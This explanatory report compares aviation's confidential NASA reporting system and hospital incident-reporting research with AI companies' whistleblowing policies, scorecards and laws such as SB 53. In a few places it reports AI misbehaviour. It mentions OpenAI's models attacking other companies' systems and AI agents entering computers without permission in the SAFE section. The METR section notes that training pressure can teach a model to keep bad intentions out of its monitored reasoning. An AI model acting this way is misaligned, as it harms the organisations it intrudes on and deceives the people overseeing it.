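If reports were anonymous from the start, analysts could not call the reporters, and NASA could not send them proof of filing. Fewer than 20 percent of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so its contents depend on which reports analysts select as well as on what reporters choose to submit.

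Most reporters no longer write to NASA directly. In 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement*, which justifies the system's paperwork to the federal government, estimated that NASA would receive 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them (85 percent) from their own reporting programmes. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warned that people may be less frank in a company's programme, and that the company may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information. An independent recipient can't correct for either problem if the company sees the report first.

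### The penalty waiver

A person who has broken a flying rule can gain something by filing. The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if four conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an event showing that the person lacks qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
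- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

A separate federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report itself in enforcement, again except for accidents and crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. The forwarded reports identify the reporter, so someone who misjudges what belongs in the system could lose the protection they expected.

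AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, advice from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that pilots can still qualify for the waiver after a controller has told them of a possible violation and given them a number to call. Such a pilot has a strong reason to file within ten days, even if nothing about the airspace or the aircraft needs fixing.

Expectancy theory explains why this works. For the engineer in the earlier worked example, the possible results of a report added up to −2.2, mainly because she feared retaliation. Suppose filing also gave her a protection she valued at +5 and thought 90 percent certain. That would add 4.5 and bring the sum to +2.3, so she would report even though she still saw only a one-in-five chance of a repair. The returned strip helps make the pilot's protection this certain, because it does not depend on what anyone does about the hazard.

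The system originally offered broader immunity, and the FAA complained that it interfered with enforcement. When the agency proposed to narrow it, the aviation community objected so strongly that the administrator modified the proposal.

### Fear of enforcement and the wish for a repair

The FAA acknowledges that people who have broken a regulation may file reports to "minimize their culpability", but says this is becoming the exception as confidence in the system grows. It gives no figures for this trend, and its page cites an older version of the rules.

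The two motives can be hard to separate even within one report. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter, prints an account by a private pilot who strayed half a mile into controlled airspace near Monterey, California, for about a minute. The pilot explains that the mistake was brief and accidental, as the waiver requires, but also blames poor radio reception along that coast and asks for a new transceiver on a ridge south of Carmel.

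In the same issue, an air traffic controller describes a light aircraft crossing the path of a jet on its approach to Teterboro airport in New Jersey. Neither aircraft was on the controller's frequency, and the report contains no admission of a violation. The controller is "begging, absolutely begging" for somebody to review the approach, and says controllers have complained about it for years. A mechanic quoted in NASA's *Aviation Maintenance Heroes* (2026) found a 150-amp power cable rubbing against metal behind the instrument panel of a nearly new aircraft. The mechanic had already told the owner and the manufacturer, but wrote to NASA because other aircraft might have the same fault.

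These accounts show that both kinds of reporter exist, but not how common each is, because the newsletter's editors pick reports that teach a lesson. Any one report is unlikely to have a visible result. NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026 and issued 35 warnings, about one for every 340 reports. Reports also contribute to research and training, but someone who files only to get a particular hazard fixed will often be disappointed.

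### Which occupations report

Pilots file most of the reports. The table compares June 2026 with 2020, when the pandemic had cut the annual total to 65,656.

| Occupation | Reports, June 2026 | Share, June 2026 | Share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 5,792 | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| Flight attendants | 2,022 | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| General aviation pilots | 1,896 | 15.8% | 21.4% |
| Military and other | 1,218 | 10.2% | 3.6% |
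| Air traffic controllers | 432 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Dispatchers | 343 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Mechanics | 289 | 2.4% | 3.3% |

The 2020 figure for "military and other" combines ground staff with a small group of other reporters, so the two figures in that row may not be comparable. The share of reports from flight attendants has doubled, which could be due to more incidents in the cabin, easier forms or more airlines forwarding their reports.

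Norman, in *Whether Report?* (2023), adjusted the 2022 figures for the size of each occupation and estimated under-reporting of about 96 percent among maintenance staff, 50 percent among controllers and 32 percent among dispatchers. Norman does not state the baseline, but it appears to be the rate for pilots. If so, the figures measure how much less often each group reports than pilots do, not the share of hazards it leaves unreported. Pilots may report more because they encounter more reportable events, or because they break more rules where radar can detect it and so have more use for the waiver.

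Norman also surveyed about 400 people in the four occupations and interviewed some of them for about an hour each. Pilots described responses to a report that ranged from a discussion of what went wrong to extra time in a simulator. Almost all the mechanics and controllers said that their programmes offered little such help, and that any response tended to be punitive or feel punitive. Thirty or more technicians may work on an aircraft during heavy maintenance, but one person certifies that it is fit to fly. Airlines also outsource more than half of American maintenance, by one estimate, so workers may fear losing the contract if they report a mistake.

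Mechanics can report to NASA on a nearly identical form and qualify for the same waiver, so the law can't explain why the two groups feel differently about reporting. How their employers treat them is probably at least part of the reason.

All four groups disliked hearing nothing after they reported. One controller had so little faith in getting an answer that he reviewed the recordings of an event himself before filing. Norman found that people minded the silence much less in organisations with a good just culture, perhaps because they assumed somebody was dealing with the problem.

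### What airline safety experts see

In *Why Commercial Pilots Voluntarily Report Self-Inflicted Incidents*, Sieberichs and Kluge asked people who handle pilots' reports what makes pilots write them. In the summer of 2019, seven safety experts from one European airline spent nearly two and a half hours discussing incidents that pilots caused through their own errors or violations. The researchers identified 36 factors in the transcript, including shame, trust in the safety department, feedback, the wish to help other pilots learn, and payment for the time a report takes.

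Some pilots send in a two-line "alibi report" about a minor incident so that they are in a better position if the airline finds it when analysing its flight data. These reports add to the count but give the safety department very little information. The experts thought pilots wrote in more detail about serious incidents, when they wanted colleagues to learn from them.

Other incidents go unreported because the crew never noticed them. In one case the experts discussed, a pilot thought the aircraft had banked no more than 25 degrees, but the recorded data showed 50. A waiver or promise of confidentiality could not have led that pilot to report it. Pilots who notice a problem may disagree about whether it matters. If a crew flies for two minutes with the wrong air pressure setting, which makes the altimeter misread, one pilot may think nothing happened while the other feels obliged to report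 it. The incident may also seem less serious after two nights at home.

The experts often mentioned shame. They said that pilots found it hardest to admit to flying badly by hand, a skill they regard as their most basic, and that instructors were under more pressure because others expect them not to make mistakes. They also thought that pilots were less likely to report a rule violation than an honest error.

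The experts saw confidentiality as a mixed benefit. Pilots who distrust the airline's just culture report confidentially to protect themselves, but their superiors ought to discipline them for some of the incidents they report. The safety department must either leave that conduct unpunished or break its promise of confidentiality, which would probably reduce the number of reports it receives.

The number 36 does not measure how much each factor matters. The experts were also describing other people's motives, and they knew the pilots who had reported better than those who had not. Sieberichs worked in an airline's safety department, and the moderators knew the participants personally, which may have discouraged criticism of how the airline handled reports.

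### Just culture and pilots' own goals

Sieberichs and Kluge (2021), in *How Just Culture and Personal Goals Moderate the Positive Relation*, wrote a questionnaire about some of these factors. The German pilots' association invited about 10,000 pilots to answer it, and 202 did. They read 13 short scenarios and rated their willingness to report each on a scale of one to five. Six involved errors in handling the aircraft, four bad decisions, and three violations, such as continuing a landing approach 30 knots too fast.

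The questionnaire also measured how much extra effort the pilots put into safety generally, whether their airline practised just culture, and what they feared. It distinguished two goals a pilot might have in reporting: to change something or help others learn, and to protect themselves from liability.

| | Handling errors | Decision errors | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to report | 2.90 | 3.10 | 4.07 |
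| Correlation with general safety effort | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with just culture | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with fear | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Correlation with the goal of change | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with the goal of protection | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

Just culture mattered most for reporting violations, where a pilot has most to fear from an unjust employer. General safety effort also mattered less when just culture was strong. Among pilots who rated their airline's just culture one standard deviation below average, each extra point of safety effort went with about 0.34 points more willingness to report a violation. Among those who rated it one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A good just culture may therefore bring in reports from people who are not especially public-spirited,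 so that the record depends less on a few enthusiasts. But pilots who rated just culture highly were already near the top of the scale for willingness to report, which left little room for safety effort to raise it.

Fear did not significantly change the relationship between safety effort and reporting, which the paper notes contrasts with many earlier studies. This doesn't show that fear is harmless, because fearful pilots were clearly less willing to report violations. Fear and just culture were also so strongly negatively correlated (−0.61) that fear and a poor just culture may be largely the same thing.

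Pilots rated the goal of change at 4.20 on average and the goal of protection at 3.12. The wish for protection had almost no direct relationship with willingness to report, although it slightly strengthened the effect of safety effort for handling errors. This seems to contradict the experts' stories about alibi reports, but only about 2 percent of the invited pilots took part, and the invitation said that the survey aimed to increase flight safety. Sieberichs and Kluge accept that pilots who answer such an invitation are probably also more likely to report incidents. The survey may therefore have missed pilots who file two-line reports to cover themselves.

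Pilots in the survey also said they were more willing to report violations than errors, which contradicted the experts. The scenarios may explain this. An approach flown 30 knots too fast is a serious violation that would show up in the flight data, whereas one of the handling errors was a brief loss of speed that the pilot noticed and corrected.

Larger surveys suggest that trust in just culture varies between countries. European law requires airlines to write the principles of just culture into their internal rules. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compared 539 pilots based in Europe with an earlier Australian sample. In Europe, 84 percent trusted their airline's just culture, and 33 percent had failed to report or had under-reported safety information. In the Australian sample, 57 percent trusted their airline's just culture, and 53 percent had failed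 to report or had under-reported.

The law may have helped, but the airlines and samples also differed. The Australian figure for trust is uncertain too. *Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* surveyed 270 pilots and found that 54 percent lacked confidence in their organisation's just culture, so fewer than half would have trusted it. The main reason those pilots gave for under-reporting was fear of reprisal from their employer, which a regulator's waiver does not address.

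### How researchers measure under-reporting in hospitals

Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and Preventing Medical Mishaps*, put the share of hospital adverse events that go unreported at 50 to 96 percent. Researchers need a second count of events to calculate such a figure. Usually, they have trained staff read patients' records for signs that something went wrong, then check whether anyone reported it.

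Cullen, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *The Incident Reporting System Does Not Detect Adverse Drug Events*, identified 54 cases of harm caused by drugs in an American hospital. Staff had reported three of them, or 6 percent, so the under-reporting rate was 94 percent, near the top of the range.

Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital*, compared two sources for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital:

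| Where the incident appeared | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Patients' records only | 270 |
| Staff reports only | 21 |
| Both | 33 |
| Total | 324 |

Staff had reported 54 of the 324 known incidents, or 17 percent. The records showed that patients were harmed in 110 admissions, and the reporting system had picked up only six of these, about 5 percent. The records missed 21 incidents that staff had reported, so both sources probably missed others, and the true reporting rate is probably below 17 percent.

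The method also affects the result, because reviewers may count events that staff do not consider reportable, as in the US inspector general's reviews. Much hospital under-reporting is therefore closer to the pilot's misjudgment of the bank angle than to a decision to keep quiet.

### What stops doctors and nurses from reporting

*Development of a Theoretical Framework of Factors Affecting Patient Safety Incident Reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 studies with nearly 30,000 participants. It counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common barrier, with 161 mentions (22 percent), followed by the reporting process, with 110 (15 percent). Features of the organisation were the most common of the things that encouraged reporting, with 97 of 372 mentions.

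These counts show what researchers and their participants talked about, which may not be what prevents the most reports. People can easily mention fear in an interview, but not an event they failed to recognise.

Nurses generally report more than doctors. *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. Nearly all knew their hospital had a reporting system, but 89 percent of nurses had ever filed a report, compared with 64 percent of doctors. Only 43 percent of doctors knew how to get the form, compared with 88 percent of nurses. Many doctors therefore had low expectancy, which their hospitals could have quickly raised by showing them how to get the form.

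Nurses and doctors both cited lack of feedback more often than any other barrier to reporting (62 percent of nurses and 58 percent of doctors). Staff were most likely to report events with an immediate and obvious result, such as a patient's fall, and least likely to report near misses and harms that develop slowly, such as pressure sores. A shortened AI test belongs with these less-reported events, since any harm might appear months later and nobody may trace it back to the test.

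Lawton and Parker (2002), in *Barriers to Incident Reporting in a Healthcare System*, tested whether written rules affect reporting. They gave doctors, nurses and midwives in the English health service short scenarios in which a colleague followed a protocol, broke one, or improvised because none existed, and they varied the outcome for the patient. Participants were more likely to tell a senior colleague when someone had broken a protocol, even if the patient was unharmed. Doctors were especially reluctant to tell a senior colleague. Nurses work under more protocols than doctors, which may be another reason they report more.

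### An intervention that raised reporting

*Evaluation of an Intervention Aimed at Improving Voluntary Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (Evans, Smith and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to change reporting in ten South Australian hospital units, which were compared with ten others. The first ten received intensive training, a one-page form, a telephone line, the option to report anonymously, and better feedback.

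Reporting on the wards rose by about 60 more reports per 10,000 days of patient care than in the comparison units. In emergency departments it rose by about 40 per 10,000 patient visits. Nurses accounted for almost all of the increase on the wards, while doctors' reporting increased only in emergency departments. Staff sent in 1,005 of the short paper forms and made 264 telephone calls.

The researchers did not assign units at random, and they made all the changes at once, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of the shorter form. The extra reports the intervention produced were disproportionately about documentation, clinical management and aggression. A hospital that saw only the totals might have concluded that its wards had become more violent.

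### What AI engineers would need

Three things encourage pilots to report incidents: shared professional standards, a legal incentive, and flight data that can expose an incident even if they don't report it.

AI engineers have fewer clear rules than pilots or hospital staff. A pilot holds a licence, and an airline sets a height by which an approach must be stable, so a crew can tell when they have broken the rule. AI engineers need no licence, and their field has not agreed on what an incident is. But a company can write its own rules. If a test plan barred anyone from releasing a model until a stated share of the tasks had run, an engineer who saw a model released before then would be reporting a broken protocol instead of a difference of opinion. Lawton and Parker's results suggest this would make her more likely to tell someone senior.

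The third advantage is the easiest to reproduce, because computers already log which tests ran and when. But pilots know that the airline analyses its flight data, while an engineer who thinks nobody will compare the log with the test plan has no reason to file a report even to protect herself. A company could make that comparison automatically before each release. It would then learn about shortened tests without relying on anyone's courage to report them, and could use voluntary reports to find out why the tests were shortened. Like airlines, it would also receive some two-line reports written for self-protection.

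The legal incentive is much harder to copy. The FAA can offer to waive a penalty because it can suspend a pilot's certificate. An AI engineer's employer can punish her, but no regulator has a similar power over her, so no regulator can make the same offer.

One reply is that aviation also lacked these conditions at first and built them after a crash. Its reporting system grew from about 400 reports a month in its early days to nearly 12,000 in June 2026. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American fields that have since developed their own reporting systems.

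The railways offer the most useful precedent for AI. NASA runs a similar reporting system for them, under agreements between individual railway companies and the federal regulator. It can protect people who report from action by their employer as well as from fines. An AI company could sign such an agreement without waiting for anyone to license engineers. The railway system is small, with about 4,000 reports expected a year against aviation's 126,000, though it also covers fewer workers.

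The reply is less convincing about trust. Hospitals have had reporting systems for decades and still miss many of the events that harm patients. American mechanics have the same reporting system and waiver as pilots, yet many still expect to be blamed. A government or company can create a channel fairly quickly, but people's trust in it depends on what happened to the last colleague who used it.

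Aviation's waiver of penalties would also not encourage anyone to report the shortened test, because it benefits people who report their own honest mistakes. The manager stopped the test on purpose and would not qualify, and the engineer who saw it happen broke no rule, so she has no penalty to escape. A waiver might bring in reports from engineers who misconfigured a test or misread a result, but to hear from this engineer, the company would have to protect her from her manager.

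## Reporting policies at AI companies, legal protection and what is known of their use

Several AI companies promise in written policies to protect employees who report, and a few laws require them to. The engineer with the shortened test can learn from these policies and laws what she can reasonably expect if she reports, but not whether her company would keep its promises.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

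In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that the reporting policy did not cover other kinds of misconduct, which Anthropic said it handled under unpublished policies.

Anthropic revised its reporting policy in February 2026. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said it had added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches. The engineer could use the informal option to find out whether the shortened test broke a rule before she accused anyone.

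The broader *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) issued in January, distinguishes misconduct, including deliberate breaches of company rules on testing AI, from "AI safety concerns", meaning any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. The policy's examples of the latter include gaps in OpenAI's launch processes and in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

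| | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 revision | OpenAI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Anthropic says it also protects former employees, contractors and suppliers | Employees, interns, contractors and others working for OpenAI |
| Which concerns count | Suspected breaches of the RSP | The same, with a private policy for other misconduct | Misconduct and AI safety concerns |
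| Who receives reports | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer | More channels than before | Managers, HR, Legal or Compliance for misconduct; Compliance for safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not settled |
| Anonymity | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, a reporting tool | Anonymous reports, with replies through the system | Anonymous reports through the company's Integrity Line, with replies through the system |
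| Follow-up | A promise to monitor how well the policy works | No deadlines that the Future of Life Institute could find | For misconduct, a reply within two working days and an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, a notice when the review ends |
| Retaliation | Banned | Banned, with a list of examples | Banned, with a possible check 30 to 45 days after some cases close |

At OpenAI, the response would depend on how the engineer described the shortened test. If she says her manager deliberately broke the testing policy, investigators will collect documents, interview people and decide whether a violation occurred. If she says the model was released with a gap in its testing, Compliance will ask experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Compliance can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI says this review is not a formal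 investigation. The policy therefore gives her a reason to make an accusation, the kind of report most likely to anger her manager.

The milder procedure might still suit her case. If the executives who approved the release did not know that most of the test tasks had not been run, they did not have enough information. But if they knew and released the model anyway, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made a business decision, and she could not appeal.

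At Anthropic, much depends on whether the shortened test breached the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the company can change what counts as a breach. The policy reached version 3.4 in July, five months after version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for weakening an earlier commitment to pause development. An employee who saw the company continue development where the old rules required a pause might no longer have a breach to report.

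Besides the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the RSP, Anthropic lists an emergency alert system and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its commitments. It also told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policies cover credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been violated. Outsiders cannot check this because the broader policy is private.

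Both companies ban retaliation, but it can be hard to prove. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, and excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish an engineer for reporting could give her a poor performance review. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a negative review can count as retaliation, but the engineer would have to show that her report was the reason for the review.

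OpenAI also allows staff to go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first, but its policy lists media leaks as misconduct. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) said it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets.

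### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's public code of conduct lists reporting channels and bans retaliation, but the detailed rules are in internal documents. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November, Google DeepMind described one of the strongest systems of any company. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that employees can go to regulators if it misses these deadlines.

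Meta has a private Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which it summarises in its public code of conduct. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Employees could report anonymously, and every report would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Engineers might hesitate to report a decision made by either executive, because that executive would receive the report.

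xAI publishes the least of the three. Asked in July 2025 why its policy was private, it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the policy applied only to xAI employees. Its November answers described a policy that covered breaches of the law but not breaches of its own safety framework or other credible safety concerns. It allowed anonymous reports, but it specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, no deadlines and no particular forms of retaliation that it banned. The shortened test would probably fall outside this policy unless it was illegal.

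If a company keeps its policy private, people choosing between job offers can't compare it with other companies' policies and outsiders can't point out its gaps, though it can still protect employees who can read it. Outside criticism seems to have had some effect at OpenAI. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the January revision at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received them.

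### Scoring the policies

The Future of Life Institute has scored these policies three times. It rates 29 features from 0 to 10 in five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. A company's score is the average of its five group scores. The institute drew the features partly from ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. In its July 2025 scoring, it gave that standard 8.35 as a "gold standard" for comparison.

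| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The July 2026 scores replace the earlier ones, although xAI's is still based on its answers from November 2025. The 8.35 for ISO 37002 is not quite comparable with any of these scores because it excludes the AI-specific provisions, which a general standard does not have. Excluding them from OpenAI's July 2025 score would lower it from 3.56 to about 3.4.

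The institute gives a feature zero when it has no information about it, so a company can raise its score by answering questions. Between July and November 2025, Google DeepMind's score tripled and Anthropic's nearly doubled, though neither had a public whistleblowing policy in that period. Both answered the November survey but not the July one, which only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI answered. The higher scores probably reflect the institute's new information more than any improvement for employees.

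Some of the individual ratings are also hard to explain. In July 2026 the institute gave OpenAI zero for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators, although OpenAI's policy says that the Integrity Line allows this and the institute had given it 10 the year before. Correcting that rating would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's. In its November ratings (Future of Life Institute, 2025), the institute gave Google zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although Google told the institute that same month that it did so.

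Small differences between the top three companies therefore mean little. The ratings are more useful for finding what every company lacks. In July 2026, all nine companies scored zero for checking whether reporters face retaliation in the year after a case closes, and for tracking how well their reporting systems work.

A change in one company's rating can also reflect a real improvement. OpenAI's ratings for acknowledging reports and giving feedback rose from 0 to 10 after it put deadlines in its policy. But those deadlines apply to reports of misconduct, so an engineer who raised a safety concern could wait longer for a response.

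### How often people use the channels

No leading AI company publishes regular figures on how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous, what happens to them, or how many reporters complain of retaliation. AIWI says that Anthropic once gave some information informally in a review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AIWI is probably referring to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's case that two of its models were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own.

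METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about Anthropic's risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. Anthropic gave no total for other subjects, so its count of zero on this topic is the only public figure on the use of an AI company's reporting channel.

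That zero does not mean there was nothing to report. METR interviewed one employee to check some of Anthropic's other answers and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview cannot establish what other employees had seen. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that its statements about finding none would be more convincing.

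The same review shows that outside questions can uncover problems. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error may have been an honest mistake that no employee had noticed, in which case even an excellent reporting channel would not have brought it to light.

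According to the Future of Life Institute, companies in other industries, such as Volkswagen and Siemens, publish whistleblowing statistics every year, and so does Microsoft, which develops AI. AIWI wants AI companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were with the process.

If the share of anonymous reports rose from 20 to 60 percent, employees might have become more afraid, or a better anonymous tool might have attracted people who previously said nothing. The total number of reports would help to distinguish these explanations, since a fall would suggest fear and a rise would suggest that the tool had attracted new reporters. A small company would have to ensure that such figures did not reveal who had reported.

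### Which dangers the law covers

A promise in a company policy may not be enforceable. AIWI warns that American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which lets them dismiss staff without giving a reason, and that these contracts typically override policy promises. An engineer who loses her job after reporting a shortened test therefore needs a law that covers her report. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, so they may not cover hers if shortening the test was legal.

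Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected certain employees who report to the authorities a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A danger can therefore qualify even if it breaks no law, but the risk must be one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Illinois's SB 315 contains similar provisions.

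The protection covers employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, which probably includes someone who tests whether a model can break into computer systems. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose.

The engineer might struggle to show a specific danger, since the tests that could have revealed one never ran. She may have a better case if the company broke a published commitment. Anthropic, for example, says it complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses risks such as cyberattacks. If a company skipped a test that such a framework required, it might be violating the Act, and she would not need to prove that the model was dangerous.

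SB 53 also requires companies to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly summaries that directors must receive, or the annual notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do these things anyway. Companies that comply with the law already compile figures for their directors and could publish an annual total with little extra work.

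The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online tool for insiders to report securely. The Directive's protection was due to extend to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Before then, a person using the tool could count on that protection only if the report also concerned an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety.

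The Directive does not cover a danger that breaks no EU law, but a reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a breach occurred. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing such a model after skipping most of a safety test might be a breach. An engineer in Paris could therefore have protection for reporting the shortened test even if she could not show that the model was dangerous.

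The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. As introduced, it would protect people who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one broke a law. Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that the term "public health" might cover some catastrophic risks but less clearly covers others, such as dangerously persuasive AI systems.

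The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a more recent federal bill, would create a confidential way for developers and members of the public to report incidents but contains no whistleblower protections.

For now, American engineers outside the states with AI laws must rely on older laws, such as those on reporting securities fraud, which can help an employee whose company misled investors about safety. But the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, one of the main securities laws, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who follows her company's advice and reports only internally can be left without that protection.

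### SAFE, a channel for companies

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to share AI security incidents and near misses confidentially and learn from them without assigning blame. Contributors to the draft included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had attacked the month before.

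Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the examples of an AI system entering someone else's computers without permission or exposing confidential information. After such an event, the member would warn the affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four working days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its fixes within 90 days. It would also keep the system's prompts, actions and permissions as evidence. Government agencies could observe the process but not control it.

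The shortened test would not be reportable under these rules, because no AI system had done anything wrong. SAFE could still affect an engineer who saw an agent break into another company's network. Her employer could meet the four-day deadline only if someone told it about the event, and she could cite that deadline if a manager wanted to wait.

Its designers modeled it on NASA's aviation system but left out that system's legal incentive. When Axios reported on the draft, it contained no formal protection for companies that disclosed damaging information about themselves. The alliance was relying instead on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing threat information. An Nvidia executive said there had been very little pushback.

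That habit may not carry over to SAFE. Companies usually share information about attackers, but SAFE would ask them to report attacks by their own systems, and those reports could lead to lawsuits. In an article for CircleID, a pilot who had reported to NASA argued that people disclose problems only when they believe it will make things safer, including for themselves. By that standard, SAFE gives companies little reason to report and individual engineers none, because the draft does not protect them from their employers.

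### Internal discussion or an independent recipient

OpenAI tells staff that ordinary discussion is often the best way to raise AI safety concerns, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. The argument is reasonable in the engineer's case. A colleague who knows the test could tell her within minutes whether the missing tasks matter, and the company could still run them before the release. An outside body would first have to learn how the test worked, and by then the model might be in use.

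The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later supported SB 53. This concern is well founded when an employee gives documents to a newspaper, but weaker when the employee reports to a regulator or independent body that must keep what it receives confidential.

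Critics mainly object that the company judges itself. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises people to be wary of internal channels that a company's lawyers run, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. Transformer made this criticism of OpenAI in December 2025. The following month OpenAI gave its Compliance team the central role, but AIWI says it is still unclear how independent that team is from the company's lawyers and executives.

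AIWI also cites figures suggesting that internal reporting is risky. About 75 percent of people in successful SEC cases had reported internally first, compared with 95 percent of people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If the groups are comparable, people who report internally first are over-represented among victims of retaliation, but successful cases may differ from the rest. An employer also cannot easily punish someone for a report it does not know about, so the difference may reflect the value of confidentiality more than any special hostility to internal complaints.

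Many people try both routes, as Beri and Baker's cases showed. The Transformer journalist found that almost all whistleblowers had tried an official channel before approaching the media. Ordinary discussion is probably the right place for the engineer to start, since the test can still be finished. If her manager refuses, more discussion with the same people is unlikely to help, and there may never be a record of her objection. She then needs to report to someone who does not answer to the manager or to the executives who wanted the release.

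AIWI's Third Opinion service may help insiders resolve doubts before they report. They can put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. An engineer could ask, for example, whether a company can learn anything useful from a hacking test with most of its tasks missing. A clear answer might give her the confidence to report, although the service cannot make the company finish the test.

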